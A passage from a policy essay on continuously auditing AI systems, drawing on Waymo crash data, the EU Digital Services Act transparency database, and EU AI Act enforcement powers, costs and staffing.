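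The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is suited to assessing whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries. A regulator deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable might instead compare the car with a careful, sober driver.

### An outside assessment

Teoh and colleagues used a different method, reading the description of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all driverless-car companies, which described 977 separate incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving and those that were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736, they answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos without a driver.

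They removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They also compared Waymo with whole urban areas and did not adjust for busy streets.

| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
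| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Source of Waymo's mileage | Waymo | Waymo |

The two studies found similar reductions even though their rates are far apart. Combining Waymo's rate from one study with the human rate from the other would give a reduction of either 55% or 93%, depending on which study each rate came from. For all reportable crashes, including those without injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction of 68%.

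The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable are subjective. To check them, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably counted too many Waymo crashes rather than too few. But those percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If their Waymo count were too low by the same proportion, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 64%.

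This check is also only partly independent. Teoh and Kidd chose the benchmark and classified the crashes, but Waymo supplied the crash descriptions and the mileage. Both have also co-written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. Companies do not always report fully, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, a competitor, for failing to report fully after a crash that involved a pedestrian. Still, an error in the mileage alone is unlikely to overturn the result. By Waymo's own rates, its advantage would disappear only if its cars had driven fewer than 50 million miles, not the reported 271 million. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its miles by month and place.

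A bigger weakness for continuous auditing is that Waymo's headline figures are cumulative. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 82% again after 220 million. The latest quarter added about 50 million miles. If the cars had crashed twice as often in that quarter as before, the headline figure would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. The quarter's data would be useful on their own, since 34 crashes in 50 million miles give an interval of about 0.5 to 0.95 per million. A regulator should ask for the quarterly rate and separate rates before and after major software changes.

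### When companies fill in one form differently

Waymo and NHTSA's critics argue over definitions, but other people can usually see the events that the crash reports describe. The EU's Digital Services Act relies on a common form for decisions made inside a company, and the completed forms go to the public Transparency Database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early legal and empirical analysis, welcomed the database as an advance on reports that only gave totals for periods of six months or more.

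Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. X labelled 99.8% of the content it restricted as "synthetic media", a category meant for things like AI-generated images. Pinterest and LinkedIn labelled all of theirs "other". X recorded no use of automation, yet acted on every item on the day a user posted it. Facebook stated in its own report that it had removed 46.7 million items automatically, 94% of the total, but none of its database records described a fully automated decision.

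An analyst who took these entries at face value would conclude that X moderates by hand and hosts almost nothing but synthetic media. Any comparison of automated moderation across platforms would be meaningless.

The companies' separate transparency reports were no easier to compare. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes their structure as inconsistent. The European Commission responded with binding templates and instructions from July 2025, and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the result using 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many times some platforms, on their own initiative, restricted content that broke their terms. The counts in the reports and the database should be about the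 same.

| Platform | Records in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Only Facebook and Instagram supplied the required accuracy figures for automated moderation in all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest supplied none. A regulator could not tell from most of these reports whether moderation works worse in Maltese than in German.

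Even the figures that platforms did supply are hard to interpret. For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but 0.15% recall, which is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. These figures could both be correct if few posts break the rules. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts do and the system catches one or two of them, it is still right about 99% of the time because it correctly leaves the other 99,000 alone. YouTube may instead have counted missed items in an unusual way.

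Denominators are unreliable too. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Its parent company, Google, complained that the Commission had not explained precisely how to count users.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) concludes from the study by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci that the specifications were clear but compliance was not. That is fair for languages, where the instructions were explicit, but less so for user numbers. The two failures need different remedies. Software can reject a report that has country codes where language codes belong, but it can't catch a wrong use of "synthetic media", because that is a valid entry. To catch such errors, the Commission could send every platform the same 50 example decisions and compare how they fill in the form. Cross-checks like the one in the table also take little effort, and they work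 because the law requires the same information twice.

### Keeping a series comparable

Metrics are improved, test questions leak and scoring models are retired. If a score changes after one of these events, a regulator has to know whether the system or the measurement changed.

The simplest precaution is to give each definition a version number and record that number with every result. Waymo's public data file marks whether the company reported each crash under the old or the new federal rules, and earlier releases of the file remain available. When a definition changes, the company should also recalculate old results where it can. In October 2024, after outsiders examined the data, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity and recounted its earlier crashes, which added a few to the total.

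A company that changes its method should use the old and new methods side by side for a while, if it still has both. Waymo did this when it changed its human benchmark, and published comparisons with each. Otherwise, a fleet with a steady 0.8 injury crashes per million miles would have seemed to improve from 73% to 79% below the human rate, only because the benchmark had changed. Sometimes an overlap is impossible. After NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor crashes, Waymo stopped comparing its rate of crashes with any property damage to the human rate, because no human data used the new threshold. Ending a series is better than joining two that measure different things, although a company could use the same argument to drop an unfavourable series.

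Suppose the company with the support assistant replaces its leak scanner. In June it runs both scanners on the same 20,000 outputs. The old one flags 60, or 0.30%, and the new one flags 90, or 0.45%. If the new scanner flags 96 outputs in July, that corresponds to about 64 flags from the old one, so the leak rate has barely changed.

Staff have to read the outputs on which the scanners disagree before deciding whether to change the 0.5% threshold, because the overlap does not show whether the 30 extra flags are real leaks. If the flags are false, the equivalent limit for the new scanner is higher. If they are leaks that the old scanner missed, the assistant was always worse than the company reported, and the limit should stay at 0.5%. Errors also accumulate with each conversion. If each of five successive conversions overstates the ratio by 3%, the last figures are 16% too high relative to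 the first.

When a company replaces the language model that scores answers, it also has to run the old and new models together for a time. If an outside provider hosts the old model, the company has to do this before the provider retires it, which may leave only a few weeks. A company that holds the model's files itself doesn't face this deadline.

To compare results when the test changes, the auditor can keep a copy of a model that nobody updates and run every new version of the test on it. If this reference model's score falls from 92% to 88%, the new version is harder, and a product whose score fell only from 90% to 89% has probably improved. The auditor must host the reference model, because an outside provider may change its model without notice. The reference model should also be about as capable as the product, because a harder test may barely affect a much stronger system.

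Test questions have to remain secret, or developers can train their systems on them, deliberately or not. But if the auditor replaced all the questions at once, scores from before and after the change would not be comparable. An auditor with 500 questions could replace 100 every quarter, leaving 400 in common between each quarter and the next. The auditor can also use the reference system to detect leaks. Suppose the product scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while the reference scores 85% and 84%. The new questions are only slightly harder, so the product was probably trained on some of the old ones. With 100 new questions, chance could explain a gap of a few points, so the auditor should confirm the result in the next quarter.

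### Common metrics and metrics that fit

A common metric lets a regulator compare companies and makes it harder for each company to choose a metric that makes it look good. But a metric that fits one service may not fit another. The Transparency Database's categories fit YouTube badly. In the database's first 100 days, YouTube put 94% of its restricted content, mostly advertisements, under "other", so the common form gave almost no information about what YouTube had restricted.

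*Towards More Granular Reasoning* proposes to keep a common core and add categories for each type of service. Shops could then be compared with each other in detail, but with social networks only on the core. The proposal is untested, but it seems a sensible model for AI systems. A hiring tool and an X-ray reader need different error metrics, but both can report the items needed to interpret any rate: the number of uses, how many were checked, how the checker chose them, how many of those were wrong, and the versions of the system and the metric. All hiring tools could also report the share of qualified applicants they reject, standardised to the same mix of jobs.

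The core would have to be mandatory. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites research showing that platforms formally comply with the Digital Services Act but leave out many informative optional details. The EU's monitoring template for high-risk AI will be voluntary, so providers may leave out the entries that a regulator needs to compare their systems.

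## Acting on the evidence, and what it costs

Suppose outside reviewers re-read 400 of June's rejections and find that 52 were wrong, or 13%, which is above the retailer's limit of 10%. Withdrawing the tool at once would protect applicants if the true error rate is above the limit, but would punish the retailer and the tool's provider for an unlucky sample if it isn't. A graded response starts with steps that do little damage if the alarm is false, and becomes stricter as the evidence gets stronger.

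### From an explanation to a withdrawal

The EU AI Act already contains the powers for such a response, but they will have no practical effect on the retailer's tool until December 2027. The table matches each step to the Act as amended in July 2026, using Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

| Step | What would justify it | Power under the AI Act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | One alarm | Authorities can demand documents and logs | The provider discloses that it replaced the model on 3 June |
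| Closer measurement | An explanation that does not account for the result | National authorities can evaluate the system (Article 79). The AI Office can order access and make the company keep its data (Article 75a) | An outsider draws 1,200 rejections instead of 400 |
| Corrective action | A second, independent test that confirms the breach | The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days (Article 79) | The provider restores the earlier model |
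| Restriction | No adequate correction by the deadline | Provisional measures (Article 79) | The tool may sort warehouse applications but not reject them |
| Withdrawal or recall | A breach that continues, or harm too serious to wait | The same article | The provider stops selling the tool, or its customers stop using it |

The Act does not require authorities to follow this sequence. Once an authority has found that a system does not comply, it can demand withdrawal straight away, and it probably should if the system is an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. EU product safety law normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders anything, so a correction could take five weeks in all.

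Fifteen working days is enough to check some corrections but not others. If the corrected hiring tool has an error rate of 6%, reviewers need to re-read about 300 rejections to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 10%. This is feasible because the tool produces about 3,000 rejections a week. A system that makes 300 decisions a year would not make enough of them by the deadline, so the authority would have to rely on stored cases.

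As an intermediate option, the AI Office can use Article 75b to make a provider's own commitments legally binding and close the case. A provider might promise to have an outsider check 400 rejections every week for six months. The Office can reopen the case if the provider breaks its promise, the facts change materially, or the provider's information was wrong.

Exceeding the 10% limit does not by itself break the law, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and the retailer set the limit itself. A company that sets itself a limit of 5% could therefore face an investigation at 7%, while a competitor with a limit of 15% is left alone at 12%. It would be fairer for both sides to agree in advance on a warning level that leads to questions and a higher level that counts as non-compliance. Conversely, Article 82 lets an authority order changes to a system that complies with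 the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Penalties for false figures

Continuous auditing relies heavily on figures that companies supply, so the penalty for supplying false figures may matter more than the penalty for poor results. Under Article 99, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €20 million, and a small company with a turnover of €5 million up to €50,000.

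Because of the words "in reply to a request", this fine may not cover a false report that a company publishes on its own initiative. A regulator could address this by formally requesting the year's monthly figures in advance. The AI Office can make such a request by decision, which obliges the company to answer, and can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It isn't clear that the Office will do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that developers of general-purpose models are watching whether the Office uses its information requests routinely or keeps them for exceptional cases.

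The Commission can already fine those developers up to 3% of their turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Such a fine requires intent or negligence. A single bad result is weak evidence of either, but a developer that saw its own figures worsen for three months and did nothing would have trouble denying negligence.

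Regular measurements also help authorities set fines, because they must consider how long a breach lasted and how many people it affected. If the hiring tool's rate of wrong rejections rose from 6% to 12% for six weeks, it wrongly rejected about 1,170 more people (6% of 19,500 rejections). Authorities must also consider whether the company reported the problem itself, which gives companies a reason to measure.

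### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 50 are in breach. The test catches 80% of breaches and gives a false alarm for 5% of the systems that comply. On average, it flags 40 of the 50 systems in breach and 47.5 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 87.5 flagged systems, or 46%, are in breach. If the regulator issued a fine for every flagged system, more than half of the fines would be mistakes.

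The probability that a flagged system is in breach depends on how common breaches are. It is lower than the 95% people often expect from a 5% false alarm rate, because that rate applies to the 950 compliant systems, and even a small share of those outnumbers the breaches.

| Systems in breach, out of 1,000 | Flagged systems really in breach, after one test | After a second independent test |
|---|---|---|
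| 10 | 14% | 72% |
| 50 | 46% | 93% |
| 200 | 80% | 98% |

In the middle row, the first test flags 40 systems in breach and 47.5 compliant ones. The second test again catches 80% of the breaches, or 32, and gives a false alarm for 5% of the compliant systems, or about 2.4. Of the 34.4 systems flagged twice, 93% are in breach. However, the two tests together miss 18 of the 50 breaches, compared with 10 for the first test alone. A larger second sample misses fewer. If the second test caught 95% of breaches with 1% false alarms, the regulator would confirm 38 breaches, and about 99% of the systems flagged twice would be in breach.

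The second test must also be independent, meaning that it does not tend to make mistakes on the same systems as the first. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a flaw in a scanner, and the regulator reuses that scanner. Those 24 or so false alarms will all recur, and only about 56% of the systems flagged twice will be in breach. A repeat test should therefore use a new sample and different reviewers or software.

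### What would persuade an authority or a court

The Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken practical effect, so courts have not had to decide how much a series of measurements proves under them. Older cases about discrimination and expert evidence give some idea of what judges look for.

In 1977 the US Supreme Court considered grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican-American (*Castaneda v. Partida*). The county had summoned 870 people over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of 12, but the actual number was 339. The gap was 29 standard deviations, and the Court noted that a gap of more than two or three would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

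By that standard, June's result for the hiring tool is borderline. A tool at the 10% limit would produce an average of 40 wrong rejections in 400, with a standard deviation of 6, so June's 52 is two standard deviations above that average. If the July and August samples also contain 52 each, the total is 156 in 1,200. A tool at the limit would average 120, with a standard deviation of 10.4, so the gap would be 3.5 standard deviations. The regulator should choose the three-month period in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding months until the gap looked large enough.

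The European Court of Justice took a similar view in 1993 in Enderby, a case about a speech therapist's pay. It told national courts to ask whether statistics cover enough people, whether they reflect chance or a short-term effect, and whether they appear significant. A monthly series can show whether an effect is short-term much better than a yearly audit can. The statistics did not decide either case alone, but the other side had to explain them. Requiring an explanation is also a sensible use of a first alarm.

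Also in 1993, the US Supreme Court listed questions for federal judges to consider before they admit scientific evidence, including whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether standards govern its use (*Daubert*). The list doesn't bind European authorities, but it is a good guide to what a company's lawyers would attack. For the hiring tool, the authority should be able to produce the definition of a wrong rejection as it stood before June, the rate at which reviewers disagree with each other, and a record of who held the 400 files from the draw to the verdict (the chain of custody). A daily fingerprint of the log supplies much of that last record.

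The company must then have a real chance to contest the evidence. Defendants in the British Post Office scandal lacked that chance. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices on evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to the records that could have revealed Horizon's faults. An authority that relies on automated measurements should therefore give the company the raw results and the measuring software's known faults, not just the final rate.

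The AI Act gives companies in proceedings with the AI Office a right to see the file, subject to the protection of other people's business secrets, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change any fine. This makes it harder to keep test cases secret. The authority could disclose only the cases behind a particular decision and then replace them. Regulators should budget for these replacements as a cost of fair procedure.

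Evidence also has to last as long as the dispute. The AI Office has five years from the end of a breach to impose a penalty, while companies may delete logs after six months. After a confirmed alarm, an order to preserve the data should come before any argument about what the data mean.

### What compliance and audits cost

Official cost estimates exist for the AI Act as a whole, but not for continuous auditing. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that providers of high-risk systems would together spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification. It puts the cost of documentation and providing information at about €8,000 per system.

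The Commission expects these costs to be 34% higher without harmonised standards. That figure comes from a survey in which a fifth of the firms expected costs to rise by over 80%, others expected smaller increases, and 40% gave no figure. The average seems to be 34% only if the firms that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without those firms, it is about 57%.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of a system's total cost. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the 17% to all spending on AI and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the original figure, called the result "grossly exaggerated". The think tank's figure also included a quality management system, which can cost hundreds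 of thousands of euros to set up. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this out because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Both choices could be right for different companies, since a maker of medical scanners will have such a system but a start-up selling its first hiring tool may not.

By a rough calculation, human reviewers would probably be the main cost of measuring the hiring tool. If two recruiters both spend ten minutes on each of 400 rejections a month, they need about 133 hours a month in total. At €40 an hour, the Commission's approximate labour cost for information services, their time would cost about €64,000 a year, or eight times the Commission's estimate for documents and information.

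Automation saves less time on reviewing failures than on other audit work. Paul and Nandy compared their automated checks of a chatbot with a manual audit that had taken 72 hours. The checks reproduced all the audit's findings in 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing failures the software had flagged. Each round therefore takes 75% less time, but twelve monthly rounds would take 216 hours, three times as long as one manual audit a year. Rounds with few failures to review would take less time.

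The price of outside audits is poorly documented. *the orphan line item*, a blog post, estimates that a third-party assessment under the AI Act costs €50,000 to €150,000 or more and a self-assessment €20,000 to €50,000, but these figures are one writer's estimates, not market data. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, an outside audit would be a new expense. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that providers of AI for hiring, education or law enforcement assess their own systems without an outside body.

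### Whether there are enough people

Nobody seems to have counted the auditors qualified to do this work, but Lawfare describes the unit that oversees the riskiest general-purpose models as small, and the pool of independent evaluators who could assess them as "thinner still". This scarcity could also weaken auditors' independence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns of a serious conflict of interest when the same people work as auditors and consultants, and if a company has few specialists to choose from, most of them may sell both services.

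A Commission vice-president put the AI Office's staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower count of 36 for the unit that evaluates frontier models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the safety unit to 100 and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. The Office also had less money than the UK's AI Security Institute, with €46.5 million compared with the £100 million the institute started with, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

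The Office now supervises many AI systems as well as models. The Commission estimated that these would include at least 230 systems, up to 100 more within large platforms, and hundreds of small ones. It also estimated that enforcement would require 50 more posts, which is one for every six or seven of the larger systems. If the Office received monthly reports on all 330 of these, with a 5% false alarm rate, it would get about 16 false alarms a month. If each took one person a working week to investigate, they would occupy about four people. This seems manageable if software receives the reports and officials look only at the alarms.

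National authorities have a harder task. For national supervision of the same systems, the Commission assumed ten specialists in each of ten countries and only one in each of the other 17. One specialist could hardly follow up alarms from every hiring tool and exam-marking system in a country. The AI Office may charge companies for investigating breaches, but those charges do not cover the routine work before a breach is found.

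### Objections to continuous auditing

One objection to continuous auditing is that a reassuring figure every month will make people trust a system too much. The interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) give this worry some support, since auditors and internal teams sometimes put approval ahead of rigorous assessment. Defenders can reply that a yearly certificate offers the same reassurance on older evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers yearly audits, but only if the auditor is independent and each report states what nobody measured. If the auditor isn't independent, publishing frequent figures could well be worse than publishing none.

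Measurement can also draw effort away from whatever is not measured. The retailer could reduce its tool's wrong rejections to almost zero by lowering the pass mark until nearly everyone passes. Its recruiters would then face 19,000 applications a month and might reject most of them after a glance, so qualified people would be no better off. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains why companies might behave like this. Heavy fines encourage them to meet the Act's literal requirements, but high compliance costs encourage them to avoid its substance. A second metric, such as the share of qualified applicants who reach an interview, would expose this tactic, and random checks outside the agreed metrics would catch some others. Even so, a company that knows its business better than the regulator will probably find new gaps.

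The burden on small companies is a serious objection because the number of verdicts an audit needs does not shrink in proportion to a company's caseload. Telling a 6% error rate from a 10% limit takes about 300 verdicts, which is 2.3% of the month's rejections for a company that makes 13,000 and 23% for one that makes 1,300. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, cites a Commission analysis in which complying with the Act for one high-risk system could cost a small or medium-sized company up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. By contrast, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even a stricter draft of the law would cost developers of general-purpose models only 0.07% to 1.34% of their investment in a model.

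The best reply is that employers can pool the work. If 20 small employers use the same tool, each could have 15 rejections re-read, and the provider would have the 300 it needs. This would show whether the tool works on average, but not whether one employer has set a harmful pass mark. Pooling therefore works for providers with several customers, and small deployers could be checked less often. It does not help a small provider with one or two customers, for which public money or a longer reporting period would be fairer.

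The objection about personal data has the best answer. Under Article 78, authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete the data when they no longer need it. An auditor who re-reads 400 of 13,000 rejections sees about 3% of them, and the retailer can remove names first. Secret sharing can produce figures for ethnic groups without revealing anyone's answer. Someone still has to read real applications, as recruiters already do.

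Finally, some harms are too rare or too widely spread to count. If a tool causes a serious injury once in a million uses and handles 240,000 cases a year, one injury is expected about every four years, and the risk won't show up in monthly figures. Widely spread harms can go unnoticed even when they are common. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are unrelated, a qualified person who applies to all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If all five use the same tool and it always makes the same mistakes about the same people, the chance is one in ten, although each employer still reports 10%.

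A regulator could detect the second pattern by following applicants across employers, and it can use incident reports and safety tests for rare injuries. But these methods are separate from continuous auditing, so the objection stands. Diakopoulos quotes researchers who accept that some of AI's effects on society cannot be audited. Continuous auditing should therefore not replace other safeguards, though it remains useful for errors that are common enough to measure.

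### Ways to introduce the duty

A regulator could start with a pilot in one sector, so that mistakes in the rules would affect few companies. Software that detects eye disease would be a good choice because specialists can agree on most of the right answers and manufacturers already have to monitor their devices. But success there would prove little about auditing hiring tools, so a second pilot on those would be more informative, though less likely to go smoothly.

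A regulator could also require reports from everyone but impose no sanctions at first. This would show how common breaches are, which the regulator has to know before it can judge what an alarm means. Companies would also have less reason to hide bad results. But New York City's experience suggests that few employers will publish anything if nobody enforces the duty to report. The grace period should therefore cover only bad results, with missing or false reports punishable from the first day.

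The third approach is to offer companies lighter approval in exchange for stronger monitoring. American change control plans for medical devices are a limited version of this. In the EU, this would work only for systems that need outside approval, such as many medical devices and, when providers do not fully apply harmonised standards, biometric systems. A hiring tool needs no outside approval, so its provider would gain almost nothing. The exchange would also be dangerous for systems whose worst failures are rare, because monitoring would detect such a failure only after it had caused harm.

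Reporting without sanctions for bad results seems the best general start, with a pilot in one or two sectors to work out the metrics. The delay to the high-risk rules leaves time for this, since volunteers could begin in 2027 before the rules take effect that December. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and the Act as a whole by August 2029. A pilot that began by summer 2027 would have at least a year of figures for the first review.
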